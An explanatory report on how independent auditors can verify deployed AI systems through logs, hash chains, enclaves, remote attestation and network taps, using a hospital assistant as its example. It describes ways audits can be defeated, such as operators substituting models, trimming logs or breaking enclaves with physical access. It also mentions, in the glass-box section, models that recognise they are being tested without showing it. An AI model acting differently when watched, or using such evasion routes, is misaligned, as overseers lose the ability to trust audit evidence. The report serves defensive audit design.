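# How outside auditors can check deployed AI systems through separate verification and logging layers

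## The parties, the components and three claims to check

Auditing a deployed AI system means checking from outside, while people are using it, whether the claims its developer and operator make about it are true. This is hard because one company rarely makes and runs the whole system. The developer trained the model. The operator runs the model on hardware it controls, and may be a different company. The deployment stack is everything needed to serve the model, which includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), the serving software, chips, cloud machines, content filters and the software that lets the model act. An auditor is a party independent of the developer and operator that checks a claim about the system. If the auditor has only the logs that the deployment stack produces, the audit depends on the honesty and competence of the companies being audited. One remedy is an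 audit layer, a set of components that record or check the system's work and are kept separate from the deployment stack.

Outside audits, logs and secure chips were used elsewhere before anyone proposed them for AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) brought them together in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which listed ten mechanisms for supporting developers' claims. They wanted third-party auditors with privileged access to private information, audit trails (traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation, like an aircraft's flight recorder) and security features in the chips that run AI. They also worried about a cloud service "running a less powerful model than advertised". This practice is called model substitution, and it is a concern in much of the later work. OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, said it would look to adopt some of the ten mechanisms. At the time,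 AI had no settled auditing methods or standards for audit trails.

### A hospital's assistant

As an example, a hospital's staff use an assistant to look things up in patient files, draft letters and send email. Developer A trained the model. Cloud company B, the operator, runs it on machines that have a central processor (CPU) from chipmaker C and an accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, from chipmaker D. Software company E supplies the agent harness, which gives the model its tools and runs and logs its actions. The hospital configures the harness and runs it on a server rented from B. F is the auditor.

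Split setups like this are common. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a vendor adapts a base model to draft visit notes for a health system. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To learn whether the assistant contributed, reviewers need to know which version was live at each visit, which prompt templates it used, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with few edits. In many current deployments, they write, these details are scattered across vendor documents, record-system settings, experiment trackers and email threads.

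The hospital makes three claims, and F has to check them:

1. The model in service is the one that A evaluated.
2. A person approved every email that the assistant sent outside the hospital.
3. The model behaves in use the way A's evaluation report describes.

None of these claims is ready to be checked as written. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable only if four things are fixed before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records can be obtained and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. Their worked example narrows "a person approves every external email" to a claim about emails with attachments in a single month. Each of these emails must fall within a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission before the email was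 sent. The auditor can then find that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

The claim about the model's identity also needs to be narrowed. "The model" could mean the weights alone, or the weights together with the hospital's instructions, the tool definitions and the approval step. For a claim that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues ask for matching identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. A may well have evaluated only the weights, in which case F can at best confirm that the hospital is using the same weights in a system nobody has tested as a whole. The behaviour claim is the hardest to make precise because "behaves the way the report describes" specifies no period or list of actions, so F would have to agree with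 the hospital on measurable results before starting.

### One request, from prompt to email

A doctor asks the assistant to send a patient's scan report to a specialist at another clinic. The table shows how that request moves through the system.

| Step | Who controls it | What that party could see, change or leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor types the request. The harness adds standing instructions, extracts from the patient's file and a list of tools. | The hospital, with E's software | Sees everything in plain text. Could alter the prompt, or never log it. |
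| A front-end server receives the prompt, applies filters and picks a machine. | B | Sees the prompt, unless it stays encrypted until it reaches protected hardware. Could route it to a cheaper model or delete the request log. |
| Serving software on the CPU converts the text to numbers and passes them on. | B, on C's chip | B could load other software or settings. A flaw in C's chip could let an intruder read or change memory. |
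| The accelerator runs those numbers through A's weights. | B, on D's chip | B could load other weights, or a quantized copy (the same weights at lower precision, cheaper to run). |
| The model's output calls for the email tool. The harness shows the doctor a confirmation box. | The hospital, with E's software | Could display one recipient and pass on another, or log a click that never happened. |
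| An authorization server records the doctor's approval as a grant. | The hospital's identity team | Sees who approved what. Could lose or delete the grant. |
| The mail gateway delivers the email. | The hospital's IT department | Sees each message that passes through. Has no view of mail that leaves by another route. |
| F receives copies of the logs. | Whoever exports each log | Could hand over a trimmed copy. |

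A is missing from the middle column because it finished its work before the doctor made the request. It could have delivered weights that differ from the ones it evaluated, and it cannot see what B loads unless B gives it access. C and D also take no part while the request runs, although F depends on the design of their chips.

Two steps deserve more suspicion than the rest. One is the confirmation box. When the harness shows it, the same software asks for permission, records that it got permission and carries out the action. This is why Zhao and colleagues distinguish a confirmation in the agent's own interface from a grant on a separate server. A draft internet standard that they cite also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The other weak step is the accelerator's, because F can tell almost nothing from a well-written email about the weights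 that produced it.

### Hashes, signatures and chained logs

A hash function turns a file of any size, including a model's full weights, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If A publishes the hash of the weights it evaluated, anyone with a copy of some weights can hash them and check whether they match.

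A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The signature doesn't show that the file's contents are true, because a harness with a signing key can also sign a false entry.

A commitment is a published hash that fixes a record without revealing it. The hospital can send F the hash of today's log tonight and show the log itself months later, and F can detect any change in between. (If the record is so short that an outsider could guess it and test the guess, the committing party adds a random number before hashing.)

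In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source logger of this kind. It computes each entry's hash from the content plus the previous hash, and the opening entry takes the fixed word GENESIS in place of a previous hash. The doctor's request might leave this chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
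| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:14, doctor asks for the scan report to go to the clinic | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15, doctor approves recipient and attachment | 7c1e | b304 |
| 3 | 09:16, email sent | b304 | 51fa |

If someone later changes the recipient in entry 2, that entry's hash is no longer b304. Entry 3 still contains b304, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. A forger who also recomputes entry 3 makes the chain consistent again, but with a different final hash. F can detect this only if F received the original final hash, 51fa, beforehand. F also needs 51fa to detect the removal of entry 3, because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. When the writer holds the whole chain, replaying it therefore can't rule out tampering, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far in writing that replay confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. They do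 suggest writers' signatures and anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, and an outside anchor would make these changes detectable.

Long chains are slow to check, and a Merkle tree speeds this up by combining hashes in pairs. In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the software hashes each record, combines the four hashes into two, and combines those two into a single top hash. Changing any record changes the top hash. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the log's keeper supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. That path has 27 levels in a log of 80 million events. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a proof for a log of this size takes about 3 KB, where a plain chain might need 800 MB. The paper's prototype took in 1,750 events a second on one processor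 core, far faster than any hospital sends mail.

Crosby and Wallach's design treats the keeper of the log as wholly untrusted. The keeper signs a new commitment after each event and must prove on demand that a given event is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. They acknowledge that the design also depends on other parties. Somebody must ask for the proofs, because tampering with a log that no one examines goes unnoticed. Auditors must compare the commitments they have received, or the keeper could show different logs to different people. Whoever submits events must submit them properly. In the hospital, the harness submits the events, so the design protects an event only after the harness has handed it over.

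### Enclaves, attestation and where the trust goes

Hashes help F check the weights only if F knows what B's machines have loaded, and B controls those machines. The chip isolates an enclave, or trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so even B's administrators should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. An attestation is a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, signed with a key rooted in the chip. Auditors can also run their own tests inside an enclave, which lets F examine a model without A handing over the weights.

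*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. The evidence builds up in layers as a machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the next program, typically by hashing it, before that program runs. That program then measures the one after it, and so on. The bottom layer cannot be checked this way, so someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. A machine with several parts needs evidence from each, so F needs separate evidence from C's processor and D's accelerator. F also has to make sure that the measurements include the weights, because B could run a different model if the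 attestation covered only the serving software.

If all of this works, F has to trust C and D instead of B's staff. F must trust that their chips isolate memory as designed and that nobody has extracted the signing keys. Someone also has to have read the software whose hash appears in the attestation, because a matching hash doesn't rule out a back door. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Separation changes what is in this base and may shrink it, but cannot eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had already broken the assumptions behind some enclaves, but argued that defeating one would still take relatively extreme measures. The benefit of a sound enclave therefore seems to be that B would have to attack a chip or win over its maker to swap the model, rather than just edit a configuration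 file.

The mail gateway also shifts trust, from E's harness to the hospital's IT department. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the gateway counts as independent because other teams run it and the team that runs the agent can't control it. But all these teams work for the same employer, which is making the claim. F might accept that for a routine check but not when investigating a suspected cover-up. Others have to trust F too, which is why Brundage and colleagues wanted governments and civil society to hold auditors to account.

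### Testing from outside and from inside

Black-box access means that F can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also gives F access to the weights or the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Contracts and laws also provide for levels in between.

White-box access isn't enough to check the identity claim, because A can give F a full copy of the weights and F still won't know whether B is serving that copy. With black-box access, F's test prompts do reach the live service, but B might recognise them and treat them differently, and F sees only how the service answers those prompts. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention that a model's owner could game an audit by deleting the log of the model's predictions or by switching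 the audited model for an unaudited one. Giving F more access to A's files would not stop B from doing either.

### Three questions about any record

Three questions about any record F receives are worth asking separately: whether anyone could have altered it since it was made, whether it covers every event in scope, and what F can infer from it about how the model behaves.

Hashes, signatures and commitments are good at showing whether records were altered (integrity), but they do little to show whether the records cover everything that happened (completeness). If the assistant sent another email at 09:40 and the harness wrote no entry, the three-entry chain above would still verify, and 51fa would still match F's copy. Financial auditors have long separated the two properties. Zhao and colleagues point to an auditing standard that distinguishes whether recorded events happened from whether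 every event was recorded. F can find the omission by checking a record kept by someone else. Here the gateway's log would show the extra email, provided that all external mail has to pass through the gateway. The identity claim also has a completeness problem, because an attestation from one machine at nine o'clock doesn't show what ran on B's other machines, or on the same machine after a restart at noon.

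If F had the exact weights and a complete, intact record of every prompt and output, F could recompute each answer and confirm that the model produced it. The behaviour claim would remain open, because it also covers requests that no one has made yet, and nobody can simply read a neural model's responses to those off its weights. Even for past events, an audit trail establishes what happened and in what order but leaves the causes to interpretation, as Ojewale and colleagues concede.

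*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes a simple practice that would help here, which is to list in each evidence record the claims it supports and the claims it does not. For the doctor's three entries, backed by F's copy of 51fa, the only supported claim is that nobody has changed them since F received that hash. The unsupported claims would include that the harness logged every email that day, that the doctor opened the attachment before clicking, and that the assistant will ask for approval next time.

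## Audits run inside attested hardware

An enclave can help with an audit in two ways. F can test A's model inside one, which hides the test questions from A and keeps F from getting a copy of the weights. B can also serve the hospital from an enclave, which lets F check which weights produced the answers. In both cases, F has to verify remotely what is running on someone else's machine.

### Remote attestation, step by step

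Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, trace the procedure back to the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Suppose that B now starts an enclave in which F will test A's model:

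1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the application.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys for this run.
3. F sends a nonce, which is a random value that F has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the enclave's new public key and F's nonce.
5. F traces the signature to the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares every hash with the value it expects.
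6. If everything matches, F encrypts its test questions so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them. A makes the same checks before it releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them.

The nonce stops B from saving a good report, changing the software and sending F the old report. Without the fresh keys, B could get a valid report from a genuine enclave and then redirect F's questions to another machine. Only the enclave holds the new private key, so another machine couldn't read the questions.

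The report describes the software as it was when it loaded, and the software may change afterward. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that leaves remote login open, so an administrator could log in and change the code after F has received the report. F therefore has to know that the software blocks such routes, which usually means a modified operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications that cannot send data out. I would not put much weight on their speculation that if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or harness, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require software that keeps measuring while the model runs, but the procedure they describe measures each layer only as it loads.

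Large files such as model weights often reach an enclave after it has started, so the startup hashes don't cover them. The application has to hash the weights itself and put the result in a report field that the chip signs along with the startup hashes.

Setting up an enclave has become fairly easy. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that hold a whole operating system, and according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, developers no longer have to write special software for them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.)

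### What a measurement means

The hash in a signed report shows F that B is running some fixed piece of software. To tell which software it is, F needs to know the expected hash from a source other than B, since B could supply the hash of whatever it is running.

Reproducible builds solve this. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and one changed bit changes the hash. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and the same hash. F can then compile the source and compare the hashes. F can also leave the compiling to others. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

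Nobody outside the chipmaker can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, because both are closed. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little to what F must trust, since the chipmaker's key signs the report anyway. The chip also ties the firmware's version to the signing key, so B cannot pass off an old version as a new one, and F can refuse anything below a chosen version. Every customer gets the same firmware, so B cannot use it to target F. These are good arguments against the threat of a dishonest operator, but they don't help if the firmware itself has a flaw, which every customer would share.

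When Trask and colleagues tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave on Google's cloud, outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not reproduce individual builds, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. The researchers also relied on Google's own service to verify and sign the attestation report. Their general case for enclaves, that the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to cheat the user, is weaker when one company owns the model, runs the cloud and checks the attestation.

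F can at least use a published policy to learn what to expect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft Azure service whose attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. This list is closer to what the hospital means by "the model" than a hash of the weights alone, but it would still leave out the instructions that the hospital's harness adds before a request reaches B.

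### Adding the accelerator

So far the report covers only C's processor, but F also needs a report for D's accelerator. NVIDIA, the main maker of AI accelerators, gives its recent GPUs (graphics processors, the usual kind of accelerator) their own signing keys. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company's attestation service compares the GPU's signed hardware report and the measurements from an Intel or AMD processor with reference values. The virtual machine gets its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only if both pass. This check typically happens once, at startup.

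F needs both reports. The GPU's report can show that the chip is genuine and in its protected mode, and the CPU's report shows which program is sending the GPU its work. If F can't rely on the CPU's report, a valid GPU report is little evidence of which model B is serving, so a failure at C undermines the evidence from D.

Some accelerators have no confidential computing mode. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, reports from an October 2025 industry workshop that Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, did not yet support it. Developers increasingly run their models on several clouds and kinds of chip, so F may end up testing a model in an enclave on one kind of hardware while customers use it on another.

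### The Attestable Audits protocol

A test inside an enclave establishes how one set of weights did on one day. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that also connects the test to the answers that users get later. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and the test data. The enclave then signs a statement at each of three stages:

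| Stage | What the signed statement ties together | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare (optional) | The hash of the full model and the hash of a quantized copy | The copy came from that model |
| Audit | The hashes of the tested model, test code and test data, and the result | This test of these weights gave this result |
| Answer | The model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result | The answer came from the audited model |

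The preparation stage exists because some enclaves are too small for the full model. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the model and sends it in. The enclave decrypts the model, quantizes it, hashes both versions, and encrypts and returns the quantized version. It publishes the two hashes in a transparency log, a public log designed to make later changes visible.

For the audit, a new enclave starts and both sides check it. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside it, so that malicious code from either side can't tamper with the measurements. It releases a single overall result, and the signed statement goes into the public log. Nobody outside the enclave sees the individual questions or the weights.

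The last stage is the most useful for the hospital. Before it accepts any prompts, the serving enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log. When the developer loads the model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the statements. For each prompt, it returns an answer with a signature over the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the assistant drafts a misleading letter, F can take the prompt and the draft from the hospital's records and check that the audited model wrote that exact text in reply to that prompt.

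This also helps F with the machines it hasn't checked. If the hospital's software rejects every answer that lacks a valid signature, B can't quietly send some requests to a cheaper model on an ordinary server. The signatures don't force the harness to keep every answer, though, or to send the email the model wrote.

The preparation stage deserves some suspicion. Schnabl and colleagues say it lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that an audit of the quantized copy is a valid approximation. The signed statement proves only that the copy was made from the full model, not that the two behave alike, and Schnabl and colleagues measured some differences between them. If a quantized copy is a substitute worth detecting when B serves it in secret, it is also a substitute when the auditor tests it openly.

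The published protocols also don't protect against replayed messages or replace old keys, and a real service would need to do both. The threat model excludes attacks that make the service unavailable, and a user could still try to reconstruct the model by sending it many prompts.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with its weights stored at 4 bits each to save memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation, and repeated the tests on three setups without an enclave.

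| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The enclave would take almost 23 hours to generate 500 answers of 300 tokens each, while the GPU would take about 12 minutes.

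Running the prototype in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of GPU inference. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61.

The prototype was slow because it ran on a CPU, which is far slower than a GPU, and the enclave added little to the delay. With four cores, it ran at 1.84 tokens a second inside the enclave and 2.04 without the protection, a loss of about a tenth. The cost roughly doubled, mainly because the enclave needed a larger rented machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave to run the host system. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an attested audit on a GPU with an enclave mode, which the paper predicts would bring the overhead down to perhaps fivefold.

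The accuracy column is harder to interpret. The three processor setups ran the same 4-bit model and scored between 48.6% and 52.6%, a spread the authors attribute to random sampling of the answers. The 16-bit model on the GPU scored higher than all of them, but it also had a different context size, and the enclave's score rises to 57.4% when answers that the scoring software couldn't parse are excluded. I think these results are a reason to test the version users will actually get, rather than a measure of how much quantization reduces accuracy.

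### Speed on current confidential GPUs

According to NVIDIA, its HGX B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs in protected mode with encrypted links between them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not work together, which ruled out any model too large for a single chip, but that is now out of date.

NVIDIA, the hardware's vendor, measured how much the protection slows a B300 system running Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with 4 to 256 requests at a time. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the top of the range in its table. The company says it also measured the delay before the first token, but the table doesn't include it. The figure of less than 5% that Trask and colleagues give for their own setup also traces back to an NVIDIA blog post.

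Even if the true loss were twice as large, it would be small compared with the 48-fold gap in the prototype. For ordinary tests that send prompts and read answers, speed no longer seems a good reason to refuse an audit in an enclave. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review.

### The glass-box design

Auditors may need to see more than a model's prompts and answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because the model may recognise that it is being tested, sometimes without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Developers are reluctant to give this access because someone who sees enough of the internals may be able to copy the model.

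*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes a design meant to give evaluators what they need without handing over the model's weights. The design puts the model in an enclave and adds a standard instrumentation interface, through which the evaluator requests particular measurements of the model's internals, and a component that controls which results may leave the enclave.

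*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an architecture of this kind from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Through its interface, evaluators could copy activations, alter them to see how the output changes, record which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and compute how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services.

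Controlling what leaves the enclave matters because such measurements can reveal the weights. Much of a neural network consists of steps of the form *y = Wx*, where *x* is a list of input numbers, *W* is a table of weights and *y* is the list of outputs. If an evaluator could export *x* and *y* exactly for enough independent inputs (as many as *x* has numbers), algebra would give *W*. The design therefore limits what an evaluator can take out, and is claimed to bound the risk of extraction rather than remove it. But if F may export only a score, other experts can't examine the activations behind it to check whether F interpreted them correctly.

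Another way to restrict the output is to run the auditor inside an enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a working open-source tool in which an open language model does this, carrying out commands that both parties have agreed to run on private data. This avoids showing the data to a person, but both parties then depend on another neural model's judgement, and the data might contain text written to mislead that model.

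The glass-box paper also describes three deployment topologies, or ways of arranging the facility, that distribute trust differently among those involved. Giving developers a choice is meant to encourage more of them to take part. For F, the choice of arrangement matters at least as much as the software, because whoever houses the machines has physical access to them.

The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as production-ready, but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be implemented and tested, and proposes a small pilot facility. Pour Demain has since built part of its own version. It ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight confidential-computing GPUs, with an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma say it also demonstrated the access controls. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so there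 were no secret weights to protect. They also report no attempt to extract weights through the permitted outputs, which is the test a developer would want to see first.

In the trial, enclave protection added 33% to 38% to the running time with the tool attached, compared with about 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Generating a token takes hundreds of separate GPU operations, and the serving software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool copies activations using small pieces of code that a replay skips, so the recording has to be off. The CPU must then send each operation separately over the encrypted link, where enclave protection adds most of its delay.

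These percentages compare runs with the tool attached, with and without protection, so they understate the full slowdown. In the detailed timings, ordinary unprotected serving took 0.445 seconds and the protected run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of the increase came from losing the shortcut, a loss that would also slow down an evaluator without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers under study, but nobody had built that yet. A fivefold slowdown is probably bearable because an audit is a one-off job, and it would not affect the service that customers use.

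### When the operator can reach the server

These audits depend on the chip's owner being unable to extract its secrets. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat Intel's CPU attestation and the NVIDIA GPU attestation that depends on it, and can also expose secrets inside AMD's enclaves.

Intel and AMD both published advisories. They said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model (the list of attacks the products are meant to resist), according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel also indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with a microcode update, so they will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

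The chipmakers' position is reasonable for the customers they mostly have in mind, who trust their cloud company and worry about intruders. It is much harder to accept in an audit, where the company that owns the building may be the one being audited. *Attestable Audits* relies on memory encryption to protect against physical attackers. Its prototype used Amazon's enclaves, but the paper offers Intel's and AMD's as alternatives. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. Auditors can no longer rely on either paper's claim for the processors that Chuang and colleagues studied.

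One remedy is to check where the machine is located. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a server is in a secure cloud site before trusting it, and a stricter version that accepts only listed processors known to be in guarded places. Several blockchain projects were already introducing both. For F, this would mean keeping a list of the individual chips that may serve the hospital and refusing signatures from any other.

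How much that helps depends on who guards the site. If B is a large cloud company with no stake in A's reputation, its guards and access records make it difficult for a single dishonest employee to interfere, and F faces only the smaller risk that B as a company decides to cheat. If A runs its own model in its own data centre, as many developers do, the guards work for the company that F is auditing. In that case, a neutral site would be better, with F or another outsider controlling who gets in. I think who guards the site matters more for the glass-box design than any detail of its interface.

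Revocation is another remedy, but it works better against software and firmware flaws than against leaked keys. When researchers find a flaw in the enclave's software, verifiers can stop accepting that version's hash, and they can reject firmware below a safe version. Neither step would have caught the 2025 attack on Intel's attestation, because the attacked machine had Intel's fully up-to-date status. A manufacturer could withdraw trust from a single chip, but only after someone discovers that its keys have leaked. Every report the chip has signed since the leak is then in doubt, and the date of the leak may be unknown.

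### Several vendors at once

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step independently on enclaves from several vendors, so people can choose later which attestation to trust. Using several vendors makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it also makes a leak more likely.

Suppose an auditor runs the same audit in enclaves from three vendors, and each enclave has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If the auditor accepts a result only when all three agree, an attacker has to break all three to make the auditor accept a false result. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But each enclave needs its own copy of the weights and test questions, so one broken enclave is enough to leak them. The chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%, up from 10% with a single vendor.

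Integrity improves only if F requires agreement among the three attestations. If F accepted any one of them, an attacker could pick the weakest enclave, so adding vendors would reduce integrity. Random sampling alone moved the prototype's accuracy by up to four percentage points between setups, so F would also have to fix the sampling in advance or define how much difference still counts as agreement.

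The assumption of independence is also optimistic. The same research demonstrated attacks on both Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and two systems with different processors may still both use NVIDIA's GPUs and be in the same building. A second vendor adds the most protection when a different party also controls its machines.

Whether to use more vendors depends on what F and A need to keep secret. If the model is open-weight and the benchmark is published, nothing can leak, so adding vendors only costs money. When the model is proprietary and the questions are secret, A has good reason to insist on one enclave in one well-guarded place, and F then has to accept weaker evidence.

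## Recording outside the operator's chips and re-running samples

An enclave produces its evidence on the same chips that do the work, so F has to trust the companies that made those chips and the people who guard them. F could instead use separate devices to record what passes in and out of B's machines, and later examine samples of that record on other computers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to do this that doesn't require a chip both sides trust.

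The paper is a 2026 working draft that Cankaya wrote for MIRI. Its system is meant for agreements similar to arms control treaties between rival states, such as the United States and China, where one side runs the hardware, the other checks it, and either may cheat or spy. The whole system is still at the design stage, and Cankaya published the draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes. Much of the system would also make sense in a commercial audit, with B running the hardware and F checking it.

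### From the network tap to the verdict

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing along a cable. Taps are an established technology. For example, the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic.

In Cankaya's design, B groups its accelerators into pods of perhaps a few hundred, and each pod can communicate with the outside only over cables that have taps on them. The doctor's request would leave a record in five steps:

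1. The request enters the pod over its front-end link, the cable that carries prompts in and answers out. The tap copies everything on the cable, including other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' logins.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It doesn't interpret the contents, so one hash may cover the end of one letter and the start of another.
3. The signed hashes leave over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives B and F identical copies. Both store them and note when they arrived.
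4. B computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent F nothing else.
5. B keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request.

The tap doesn't send timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits. F now has a commitment to all the traffic but can't read any of it.

The evaluation can happen at any time while B still has the plaintext:

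1. F picks hashes at random and sends the challenge over a one-way link to a set of isolated computers in B's building.
2. B supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. The computers hash the plaintext, compare the result with F's commitments and reassemble the request.
4. They run the declared model on the request again and compare the output with the recorded answer.
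5. They check the workload against the agreed rules, such as a list of permitted models.
6. If all the computers reach the same verdict, they release it in a format that B and F agreed beforehand. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may contain only the challenged hashes.

The settings include the chip type, the exact weights at the precision B served them, the software versions and how B split the work between chips. They also include the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so B has to log one extra number for each step. Cankaya reports exact replay of this kind for one small open model, Qwen3 4B.

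The check can fail in three ways. If B can't produce plaintext that matches a hash, B fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, B may have declared the wrong model or settings, or some equipment may be faulty, and an investigation has to follow. If the isolated computers get different results, they release nothing, and this also triggers an investigation. F could rig its own computer to cause such mismatches and leak one bit of secret information each time, so B and F have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

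### Simple recorders and cables that both sides can inspect

F couldn't rely on a tap that B made, and B wouldn't want F to install a device that might send customers' data out of the building. Between rival states, buying the tap from a neutral chipmaker wouldn't solve the problem. Cankaya cites researchers who showed how to sabotage a chip during manufacturing by changing only the trace elements in its silicon. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to Cankaya they have failed with all but extremely simple chips.

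The taps in this design are therefore as simple as possible, with fixed logic instead of software, and they read only the addressing and transport information on each packet. Ideally, several taps from separate supply chains would hash the same traffic and compare results, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way to give F a false record.

The only parts that both sides must trust are passive ones, such as fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. Splitters also let B and F check each other as the hashes leave the building:

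- One splitter gives B a copy of everything F's tap sends, so B can confirm that it contains only correct hashes.
- B converts the signal from light to electricity and back to light, and can send it on at random intervals. This removes any message that the tap hid in the light or its timing.
- Another splitter returns a copy of B's output to F's device, which confirms that B forwarded the hashes unchanged.

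The isolated computers follow the same principle. B, F and a third party each supply a small cluster, all three clusters receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their verdicts match. But re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to secure fully. Each cluster would therefore have a simple controller that passes the heavy computation to an untrusted accelerator. The controller sends the accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer that B recorded, so a compromised accelerator can't produce a match without doing the computation.

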